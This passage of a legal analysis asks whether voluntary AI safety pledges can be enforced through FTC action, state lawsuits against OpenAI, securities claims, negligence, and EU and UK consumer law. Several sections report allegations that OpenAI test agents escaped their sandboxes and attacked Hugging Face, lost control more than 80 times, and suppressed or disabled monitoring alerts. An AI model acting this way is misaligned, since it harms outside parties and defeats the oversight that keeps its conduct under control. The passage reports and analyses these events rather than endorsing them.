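Ferguson explained his approach at a Reuters event on 25 September, four days before the companies signed the Joint Commitment. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he said it was too early for new AI laws and that the government should first see whether product liability and consumer-protection law were enough. If they weren't, legislators should not listen only to the established companies about how to regulate them. He also objected to describing AI agents as if they were people. He argued that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone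 told it to do, and he thought companies were using such language to avoid responsibility.

This position is compatible with the commissioner's earlier defense of Rytr. In that case, the FTC was holding the developer responsible for what its customers might do. OpenAI was running the July tests itself, and no customer had told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that this creates a de facto federal standard requiring companies to keep tamper-proof logs of who authorised an agent's task and what limits applied. That reads a lot into one conference remark. The FTC has not issued a rule on logging, and poor records alone would not violate Section 5, though they might make it hard for a company to rebut the agency's version of events.

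### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated, share the same counsel and use large identical passages in their complaints. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about products that were harmful. Like Florida, whose case was still pending, they also object to claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable.

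The states accuse OpenAI of creating a façade of safety. They cite its origins as a non-profit, its unfulfilled pledge on computing power, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The age ratings may be their best example, because a parent choosing an app for a child could easily see and act on them. An enforcer would have much more trouble showing that a parent chose ChatGPT because of OpenAI's research budget.

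The suits differ. Montana brings claims under its privacy law over the collection of data, especially from minors. Iowa, which led the fifteen-state letter in August, adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The complaints cite the company's admissions about Hugging Face as evidence that agents can act maliciously against a user's wishes.

According to Boone, OpenAI replied in a statement that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model. Eight courts will apply eight states' laws, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another on nearly identical allegations.

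### California's complaint

California's case, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, is the closest of the ten to a dispute about frontier safety promises because it focuses on how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Most of the others concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the July attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

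California alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. According to the state, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models, and it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, which California cites as evidence of serious gaps in monitoring.

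If OpenAI promised constant oversight of its experiments, that delay will be hard to explain. But the complaint's introduction paraphrases the assurances, and the case will depend heavily on their exact wording. "Robust monitoring" is vague enough for OpenAI to argue that its monitoring was robust and failed anyway. A statement that agents could not reach the internet during tests would be much easier to prove false.

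California also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Breaking a policy does not deceive customers who never heard of it, but it can be evidence of deception if the company told the public that it followed the policy or published the policy as a description of its practice. The state will therefore have to connect each policy it says OpenAI broke to something OpenAI said outside the company, at least for the deception part of its case.

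The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. In a passage of the complaint quoted by Boone, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. He also cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

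California pleads two legal grounds, its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provision. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "fraudulent" part, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on them. The "unlawful" part lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, and California's frontier AI statute now makes companies' own safety commitments legally binding, as Fortune (2026) notes. However, the front page of the complaint does not cite that statute.

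*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant and the return of money people lost. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million subscribers who read a misleading assurance, the defendant would owe $2.5 billion. California also wants an order forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models, which could matter more to the company than paying $200,000.

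Public nuisance, the second ground, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. It requires neither a misleading statement nor a customer, so it avoids the weakness of deception law in cases where a rogue agent attacks a stranger. In 2017 a Californian appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI could answer that it was running an experiment, not promoting a product, and that the July attack hit one company rather than the public. California would reply that anything connected to the internet is at risk from the next escape.

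OpenAI has so far responded through the press. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company said it had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. It also promised to keep working with the attorney general. Better safeguards since July might persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they don't show that what OpenAI said before July was true. A court may soon test the argument that other labs have the same problem, since four nonprofits have sued five developers under the same law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

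### Does any action rest on a government-brokered pledge?

Florida's complaint never mentions the White House or Seoul commitments. It relies on advertisements, OpenAI's statements about its mission, its safety framework and its promise about computing power, all of which came from the company. The only pledge mentioned in Bernard and Hendrix's account of the eight October suits is also the one on computing power.

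It is less certain whether California's case involves a government-brokered pledge. The introduction to its complaint, which sets out the state's theory, attacks OpenAI's own assurances and internal policies without naming such a pledge, and Boone and Smalley don't mention one in their reports. California could still use a pledge as supporting evidence, but nothing in the introduction suggests that its case depends on one. The FTC has not filed a complaint, and none of the reported subjects of its demands specifically concerns the pledges. The agency also has not publicly taken up EPIC's accusation against the seven original signatories.

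Florida may have missed an opportunity by not citing the White House testing pledge against OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how well it tested ChatGPT, but the text of the complaint does not quote OpenAI describing its testing as adequate. The pledge, made ten months before GPT-4o came out, would have supplied an express promise. It might also have helped OpenAI, because it requires internal and external testing but no particular amount, and OpenAI later reported that more than 100 outside testers had worked on GPT-4o. Florida's main objection is that the testing was too hurried, which the pledge does not address.

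The texts are also a poor match for the Hugging Face incident. The 2023 testing pledge covers checks before a model's release but does not specify how securely a company must run them. The Joint Commitment covers models that enter other systems, but OpenAI signed it more than two months after the attack. The Seoul commitments fit best because they cover risks throughout a model's life. But they work through each company's safety framework, which an enforcer can quote directly without citing Seoul. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so an enforcer does not need the summit to explain why the company made those promises.

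A pledge could still support a case. In an opinion column for the IAPP, which describes itself as neutral on policy, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC "can also enforce" commitments like those developers made at the White House in September 2026, and that it will be watching whether they keep them. He does not explain how the FTC would prove deception, or how it would answer a company that said it had made its promise to the president, not to consumers. His conclusion is reasonable if it means that signatories have no immunity from Section 5, but he makes enforcement sound easier than it would be.

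The first real test cannot come before 31 December 2026, the deadline for the six signatories to hire an external auditor. A company without an auditor today has not broken its promise. A missed deadline would also put FTC chair Ferguson in an odd position. He belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, which met the signatories before the dates were announced, so a company could claim that it made its promise to the government and name him as one of the people it was addressing.

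## Can investors or injured people rely on a broken pledge in court?

Private plaintiffs don't need the FTC or an attorney general to act for them, but they have to show that the broken pledge harmed them. Shareholders can usually cite a fall in the share price. People injured by an AI system have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. A pledge helps them prove only part of this.

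### What investors have to prove

Two federal rules cover most claims. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942, bans misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in a private company. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies only to a registration statement, the document a company files before it offers shares to the public.

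| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement connected with trading in a security | The registration statement, judged on the day it takes effect |
| Materiality | Required | Required |
| State of mind | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company; directors and underwriters have a defence if they investigated reasonably |
| Reliance | Required, but courts often presume it | Usually not required |
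| Loss | The investor must prove that the misstatement caused it | The company must prove that something else caused it |

A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the information available about the company. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that investors in widely traded shares relied on a company's public statements, on the theory that the share price reflects them. An AI developer would therefore gain less here by arguing that it was speaking to the president. A shareholder who had never heard of the Joint Commitment could still argue that the share price reflected it and that she paid more as a result.

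Intent is a bigger obstacle. A listed company that sincerely promises in September 2026 to hire an auditor does not commit fraud by making that promise, even if it still has no auditor in January. Shareholders would need a later misleading statement, such as an executive telling analysts in February that an outside auditor reviews every model. If the company said nothing more, they would probably have no claim. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence breaches the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

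### When a statement about conduct is more than puffery

Courts reject many investor claims because the company's statements were too general. In January 2016 the US government barred the health insurer Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers after serious compliance failures. Shareholders sued, citing Cigna's praise of integrity in its code of ethics and its statements in annual reports that it had policies for complying with the law. A federal appeals court rejected the case in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), calling it "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". The judges thought no reasonable investor would rely on such generic language.

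Shareholders had more success against the jeweller Signet, which owns Kay and Zales, over similar language. Its codes of conduct said that it based employment decisions on merit and did not tolerate harassment, but female employees alleged that senior managers routinely harassed them. A federal judge in New York allowed the shareholders' claims to proceed in 2018. After the *Cigna* ruling, Signet asked her to dismiss the claims about its codes. She refused, partly because the company had used its policies to reassure investors about the harassment allegations. Signet settled in 2020 for $240 million, which also covered claims about its lending to customers.

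An AI company could make the same mistake. In an annual report, "We take our White House commitments seriously" resembles Cigna's language. But if an executive says it to deny a newspaper story that the company skipped its safety tests, investors could reasonably understand it as a claim that the company ran them.

A vague statement that survives a motion to dismiss can still be too general to support a class action. Goldman Sachs shareholders sued in 2010 over statements such as the bank's claim to have "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest. In 2023 an appeals court decertified the class. It found too large a gap between those general statements and the specific bad news that had lowered the share price, so the shareholders could not rely on a shared presumption that the statements had kept the price up.

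The case against the mining company Vale is a closer comparison for a pledge about safety audits. In January 2019 one of Vale's dams collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated the audits of its dams and told investors that auditors had certified them all as stable. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023. Although a regulator brought the case and it ended in a settlement, it concerned a claim that an outsider had checked a dangerous system. The Joint Commitment's signatories will make the same kind of claim once they have auditors.

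### Overstated claims about AI

The SEC has brought cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice often called "AI washing". In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after falsely claiming that its AI used clients' spending and social media data to choose investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither case rested on Rule 10b-5, because investment advisers have a separate statute with its own advertising rules.

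Later cases went beyond advisers:

- In October 2024 Rimar Capital, its founder and a director agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties over claims about AI-driven trading.
- In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had concealed how often humans had to help take the orders. It imposed no fine.
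- In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

These companies were small, and their false claims were about what their technology could do, not how safe it was. But the SEC's reasoning would easily extend to safety claims, because "outside experts test our models" is a statement of fact, just as "our AI uses your data" is.

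### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must describe itself in a registration statement, which carries much stricter liability than a White House announcement. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 as part of a plan to list on Nasdaq. The filing had not yet taken effect, so Section 11 did not apply to it that day.

The cover describes Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation as "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility, a statement that would be very hard to prove false. The cover also makes more specific statements that an investor could check. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove directors who together will form a majority of the board, and the filing describes its trustees as financially disinterested.

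In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as showing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, investors can hardly claim that Anthropic hid this from them. He also concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will take the other steps in its proposals for "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry does. Such a condition weakens a promise but makes it much less legally risky to include in a prospectus.

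Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, according to Curi, who connects that warning to the FTC's investigation. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Before the filing appeared, the website The State of AI had argued that Anthropic faced a dilemma, because a frank account of the risks would give plaintiffs' lawyers a useful admission.

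A warning about a risk mostly protects a company, because investors who read it can't easily say that nobody told them. But a company can risk liability if it describes something as a possibility after it has happened. Google discovered in 2018 that a bug had exposed users' private data on its social network Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and Alphabet settled for $350 million after an appeals court revived their suit in 2021. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems before the company filed, so a bare warning that they "could" do so would carry a similar legal risk, although the company had already made those incidents public.

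Anthropic has also published a page, last updated in July 2026, on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. A plaintiff would have to work out which pledges Anthropic claimed to be meeting already and which it said only that it was working towards, a claim that is much safer legally for the company. Section 11 would not normally cover a web page outside the registration statement, but Rule 10b-5 could.

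### Why listing raises the cost

In a hypothetical Section 11 case, an investor pays $100 a share in an offering and sells at $70 after journalists reveal that the outside testing described in the prospectus never took place. She can claim $30 a share, but if the company proves that an industry-wide slump caused $20 of the fall, it owes her $10. If the offering sold 200 million shares and every buyer were in her position, the company would owe $2 billion, far more than the FTC could usually obtain. The company could not defend itself by saying that its managers believed the testing had happened.

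In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection from private suits over statements about their future plans, provided they add meaningful warnings, but the protection does not cover initial public offerings. A pledge to hire an auditor by a certain date is a statement about future plans, so a listed company such as Meta or Nvidia can repeat it to investors more safely than one selling its first shares. After its offering, that company must publish regular reports, and each report that repeats an outdated pledge can support a new claim.

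Delaware law gives shareholders of a public benefit corporation another way to sue. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders can sue to enforce that duty if they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. In a company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would cost $10 billion, so listing makes such a suit possible for many more people. However, courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and a missed audit alone would rarely be enough.

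### Negligence and industry custom

Someone injured by an AI system usually owns no shares in the company and may never have bought the product, so their main claim is negligence. They must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that they suffered harm the law recognises. A pledge is most useful for showing a lack of reasonable care, because judges and juries often consider industry practice when deciding what is reasonable.

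The classic case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 the tug *T.J. Hooper* and another tug left Virginia towing barges full of coal, and the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, and the crews would have sheltered if they had heard the forecasts. The owner argued that most tug companies did not provide radios. In 1932 a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting an available device. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a company can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless.

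An injured person could cite the AI pledges as evidence that a developer was negligent in skipping a precaution. Six competitors signed a statement that each would use an external auditor, which suggests that this precaution is available and affordable. The argument might work even against a developer that never signed.

A defence lawyer would answer that custom is what companies do, not what they promise. If all seven original signatories broke their pledges, as EPIC alleges, there was no custom to follow. The *T.J. Hooper* court would not have accepted that as a complete defence, but the plaintiff would lose her best evidence. Courts also generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules but do not treat those rules as the legal standard. Otherwise, a company with strict rules could be liable for conduct that would be lawful for a company with none.

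Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The parents of a suicidal teenager would have to show that the missing test would probably have found the problem in how a chatbot talked to their child, and that the company would have fixed it. Outside testers who spent a month checking whether the chatbot would help with biological weapons could easily have missed that problem. Courts also mostly reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a week's sales after an AI agent disabled its payment provider would often recover nothing.

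Plaintiffs in most current injury suits do not need to rely on a pledge. According to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT caused their son's suicide. They claim wrongful death, unfair competition, and both negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes similar claims by a woman who says the chatbot fed her stalker's delusions. She alleges that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, which the company called "extremely serious and troubling", and that it did nothing more. A warning about a particular user is better evidence of carelessness than a general pledge to the government.

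In *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, a litigant from Hawaii argues that OpenAI's products are defective partly because the company deliberately removed safety measures it had once considered essential. A plaintiff could similarly use a broken pledge as evidence that a safer approach was feasible and that the company knew it.

### Does a pledge create a duty to protect strangers?

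American law does not generally require people to protect strangers, but someone who volunteers to do it can become liable for doing it badly. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) applies to a person who undertakes to provide a service to someone else and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third party. If the volunteer is careless, the third party can recover for physical harm in any of these situations:

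- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the volunteer had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the third party;
- the harm happened because someone relied on the undertaking.

In the earlier example, criminals shut down a hospital using a model that the developer had promised to have tested. If a patient died because her operation was delayed, and her family sued, they would first have to explain what service the developer was providing, and to whom. Testing its own product is not obviously a service to the White House or to the hospital. The *Restatement* also leaves open, in a neighbouring section, whether a promise is enough if the person who made it never started to carry it out.

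The family would also struggle to establish any of the three situations. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was hurt at a dangerous junction in Los Angeles where a property developer had agreed to install traffic lights but had not yet done so. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous. Skipping an audit likewise doesn't make a model more dangerous. Nor did the company take over a government duty to test the model, because the government had no such duty. To show reliance, the family would need evidence that the hospital dropped one of its own precautions because it had read the pledge, which seems unlikely.

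*Paz* differs in an important way, though, because the property developer did not create the blind junction, whereas an AI company creates its model. The patient's family could therefore argue that the company owed an ordinary duty of care for a danger it created, whether or not it had signed a pledge. That argument would be harder to make because of the criminals' part in the attack, and a pledge would not help much.

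Section 324A fits the auditors better than the signatories. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer that had carried out free safety inspections at a Florida construction site where a hoist later fell and killed several workers. An external auditor that examines a model's controls plainly provides a service to the developer. If it carelessly approves a faulty safeguard and someone is physically injured, that person could cite *Nelson*. The auditor might reply that its contract covered only a narrow check, which is easier to argue because the Joint Commitment doesn't define an audit.

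### The private suit over the Hugging Face attack

The best-known private suit over OpenAI's July hack comes from a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The complaint is dated 29 September 2026, the day OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment. The suit is not a class action; LASST wants a court order to stop the company's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

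The suit relies on California's computer crime law, not on a promise. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused its agents to do so, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". LASST also cites a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

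Under that theory, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI had permission and whether it acted knowingly, so what the company had told the public hardly matters. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were operating without proper safeguards. A safety pledge might help show that OpenAI understood the general danger, but internal alerts from the weeks before the attack would be far better evidence. California's own suit accuses OpenAI of giving the public false assurances, but the state is not trying to prove a hacking offence.

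LASST will also have to show that it has a right to sue, since the agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, which would be a more natural plaintiff. Hugging Face has demanded payment, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but does not appear to have gone to court. It might also have a claim under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether that statute can apply to a company whose agent broke in without direct human instruction. The federal offence generally requires intentional access, and California's ban on the autonomy defence does not change what a plaintiff must prove under federal law.

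## Does European and British consumer law treat signed codes differently?

European Union and British law both list breaking a code of conduct among the practices that can mislead consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act has no such rule, so the FTC has to rely on its general ban on deception. But the European and British rules apply only if a company tells consumers it follows the code, and most cases about the Seoul commitments would fail that condition.

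### The European code rule

The rule comes from the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Directives take effect through national laws, so an enforcer in Rome would apply the Italian version. Under Article 6(2)(b), breaking a code is misleading if four conditions hold:

1. The company undertook to be bound by the code.
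2. The commitment it broke is firm and verifiable, not "aspirational".
3. The company indicates in a commercial practice that the code binds it.
4. The breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have taken.

The directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by a member state's law, that governs the behaviour of companies that undertake to be bound by it. A commercial practice is anything a company does that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The European Union now expressly counts digital services as products, so a chatbot subscription qualifies.

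Few Europe-wide codes existed before the directive. Pavillon, a legal scholar, mentions an electronic trustmark called Euro-Label and a code of ethics for the timeshare industry. A shop that displays a trustmark tells its customers directly that it follows the associated code, but the Seoul commitments have no trustmark.

The sincerity defence, which could help a company in some American courts, is of little use here. Courts and agencies must be able to stop a misleading practice without proof that the company acted intentionally or negligently, or that anyone lost money. Countries must also let people and organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, sue or complain to an authority. A developer that had kept its promises might therefore be able to act against a rival that had broken its own, without proving a contract between them.

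Some false claims about codes are illegal whatever their effect on customers. A company may not falsely claim that it has signed a code, that a code has been officially endorsed, or that a public body has approved its product. A Seoul signatory could truthfully advertise that the British and South Korean governments backed the commitments, but not that either government had approved its chatbot. These bans are easy to enforce because the list of signatories is public, but they do not cover a company that signs a code and then breaks it.

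### Two Seoul promises

The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets a deadline for only one promise, to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The companies also committed to "work toward information sharing", but did not specify what they would share, with whom or by when.

| Condition | Publish a safety framework | "Work toward information sharing" |
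|---|---|---|
| Company undertook to be bound | Probably | Probably |
| Commitment is firm and verifiable | Yes | No |
| Company mentions the code in a commercial practice | Only if it uses the code in marketing | Only if it uses the code in marketing |
| Breach is likely to change a consumer's decision | Doubtful | Very unlikely |

A company would have a weak argument that it was never bound because the text calls the commitments "voluntary", since the directive's definition covers only codes that the law does not impose. A court would probably also reject the more plausible argument that the company undertook to do certain things but never to be *bound* to do them, because accepting it would let any company escape the rule by choosing a different verb.

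The promise to publish is firm. The text allows the signatories' approaches to "evolve", but that clause refers to the eight numbered paragraphs on managing risk, which come after the publication deadline. It is also easy to check whether a company has published anything. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published such policies, at a time when twenty had signed the commitments. An enforcer would find it harder to prove that a published framework was too thin. The promise on information sharing is aspirational, and a company could claim to have kept it by holding one meeting with a competitor.

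The case would most likely fail on the third condition. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes representatives of thirteen signatories, but it is a government press release. Amazon's general counsel said his company was "proud to endorse" the commitments, which does not advertise an Amazon product. Nick Clegg of Meta came closer to marketing when he mentioned the company's "latest state-of-the-art" model, Llama 3, but he did not tell customers that the commitments bound Meta.

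The directive's preamble also excludes communications made mainly for other purposes, such as annual reports and corporate promotional literature. A company could argue that this exclusion applies to a web page on its approach to responsible AI, but it could not make that argument for "We follow the Seoul commitments" next to the button for buying a subscription.

Even then, the enforcer would have to show a likely effect on consumers' decisions. This may be easier than proving materiality in an American case, because national courts judge the average consumer's typical reaction for themselves and do not need a survey. The relevant decisions include whether to keep a product as well as whether to buy it. But probably few people choose a chatbot because its developer has published a safety framework.

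The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so evidence from banks and hospitals, which could help the FTC, would not help a case under it. According to the European Commission, a separate directive mainly protects businesses from misleading advertising.

### Claims about testing

An enforcer might do better to rely on the directive's general rule on misleading actions than on the code. That rule, Article 6(1), covers false information about "the extent of the trader's commitments" and about the tests carried out on a product. It fits well if a developer advertises outside testing and then sells a model that no outsider has tested, whether or not the developer signed a code.

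The directive also makes such a claim easier to disprove. A court or agency must be able to demand evidence for a factual claim and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. In the earlier American example, the FTC had to prove that no external testing took place, whereas a European developer that could not produce any record of the tests might lose on that point for that reason alone. The enforcer would still have to show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

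### Environmental promises about the future

*Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) amended the 2005 directive to set a stricter rule for companies that advertise distant environmental goals. Ireland's Department of Enterprise gives the example of "carbon neutrality by 2030". The amendment has applied since 27 September 2026, two days before six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment.

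A company that makes such a claim must have public, verifiable commitments and a detailed, realistic plan for meeting them. The plan must set measurable targets with dates and include details such as the resources the company has allocated. An independent expert must regularly check the plan, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Under the preamble, the expert should also have relevant experience and no conflicts of interest.

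Under the code rule, an enforcer has to wait for a breach, but under the amendment, a company is at fault as soon as it advertises the goal without a proper plan, provided the claim is likely to affect consumers' decisions. The enforcer doesn't have to wait until 2030 or prove that the company was insincere.

Suppose a similar rule covered AI, and a developer advertised that from 2028 independent experts would test all its frontier models before release. The developer would have to publish a plan stating which models and tests counted, when it would reach each stage, and how much money and staff it had set aside. An outside expert would check its progress, and subscribers could read the results.

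The Joint Commitment would fall well short of this standard because it does not define "independent" and keeps the auditor's findings inside the company. A company that wanted to advertise the Seoul promise on information sharing would first have to make it measurable.

The amendment does not cover AI safety, because it defines an environmental claim as one about effects on the environment. A developer must comply if it advertises that it will run its data centres entirely on renewable power by 2030, but the amendment does not require it to have a plan when it promises safer models.

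The amendment also adds a product's "social characteristics" to the subjects on which companies may not mislead consumers, and its preamble gives ethical commitments, such as animal welfare, as an example. A lawyer could try to argue that AI safety is a social characteristic, but the requirement for a plan would still not apply. Another provision bans labels that promote a product's social characteristics unless they come from a public authority or a certification scheme with independent monitoring. This ban might cover a "responsible AI" badge that a developer designed for itself, but not a promise in ordinary text.

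The Commission is reviewing the 2005 directive as part of its work on digital fairness, and legislators could use the review to extend the rule on future claims.

### The British rule since 2008

The United Kingdom adopted the directive's rules, including the one on codes, in the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008, while it was still an EU member. According to a Bromley Council guide, part of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced these regulations in April 2025.

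The rule on codes remains, with new wording. Failing to meet a requirement in a code can be a misleading action if the company has no discretion over the requirement, compliance is verifiable, and the company "asserts" that it complies with the code. As in the EU, the failure must also be likely to change the average consumer's decision.

The condition on discretion could exclude the strongest promise made at Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model exceeds them. The promise to publish a framework does not give companies that discretion.

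The new wording on compliance looks narrower than the European rule. A company that writes "We signed the Seoul commitments" indicates that they bind it, but does not quite say that it complies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer regulator, seems to read the condition broadly. Its guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (UK government, 2025), describes a company that displays the logo of a sustainable-wood code in its advertising but sells hardwood from endangered rainforests. The guidance treats this as a breach, even though the example mentions no explicit claim of compliance.

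The CMA also considers a breach of a code "highly likely" to affect consumers' decisions, because membership generally increases trust. This would help an enforcer with the hardest part of a case about the Seoul commitments, but the guidance does not bind courts. The hardwood example also assumes that the code matters enough to the customer to affect the purchase. Someone who looks for a sustainability logo before buying a table plainly cares about the wood, but few chatbot subscribers are likely to have heard of the Seoul commitments.

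A smaller problem is that the 2024 Act covers only conduct from 6 April 2025, about two months after the Seoul deadline. The 2008 regulations still govern earlier conduct. But a signatory that still had no framework in 2026 and advertised its compliance could face a case under the 2024 Act.

Falsely claiming to have signed a code is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Breaking a code is not a crime in itself, but a signatory that falsely tells customers it complies may commit a separate offence of giving them false information.

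### Fines and cases so far

The CMA can now fine companies without first going to court. According to the guidance, the maximum is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CMA can also act against foreign companies that direct their business at British consumers, which matters because most of the leading signatories are American.

The CMA's fines have been far smaller in practice. Its *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reports that it opened investigations into 14 businesses in the first year and imposed fines totalling £4.7 million. Most of that came from the company behind the AA and BSM driving schools, which paid £4.2 million over how it displayed fees on its booking sites, according to White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences*. Travers Smith's *B2C businesses 5 key lessons from the CMA's recent consumer enforcement activity* reports three infringement decisions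 with fines of close to £8 million, and describes pricing as a key focus.

Maximum fines in the EU vary between countries. When authorities from several countries cooperate on a major cross-border case, the maximum fine under national law must be at least 4% of the company's turnover, or at least €2 million if its turnover is unknown, as legalblog.ie's *Unfair Practices* explains. The percentage applies to turnover in the countries concerned. If a developer earned €3 billion there, the maximum would have to be at least €120 million.

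Consumers may also have their own claims, which Section 5 does not give them. EU countries must give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. British consumers keep some rights under the 2008 regulations until the government replaces them.

At least one authority has used the directive's general rules against an AI company. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek over whether it had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent information. The case did not concern a breach of a signed code, and DeepSeek was not among the original Seoul signatories.

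## How can a pledge without sanctions shape later law?

A pledge that no court would enforce can still affect later legislation. Lawmakers might copy its wording or decide that it makes a law unnecessary. Most theory on this comes from international relations, because governments often sign texts they do not want to be legally binding.

### Three dimensions of legalization

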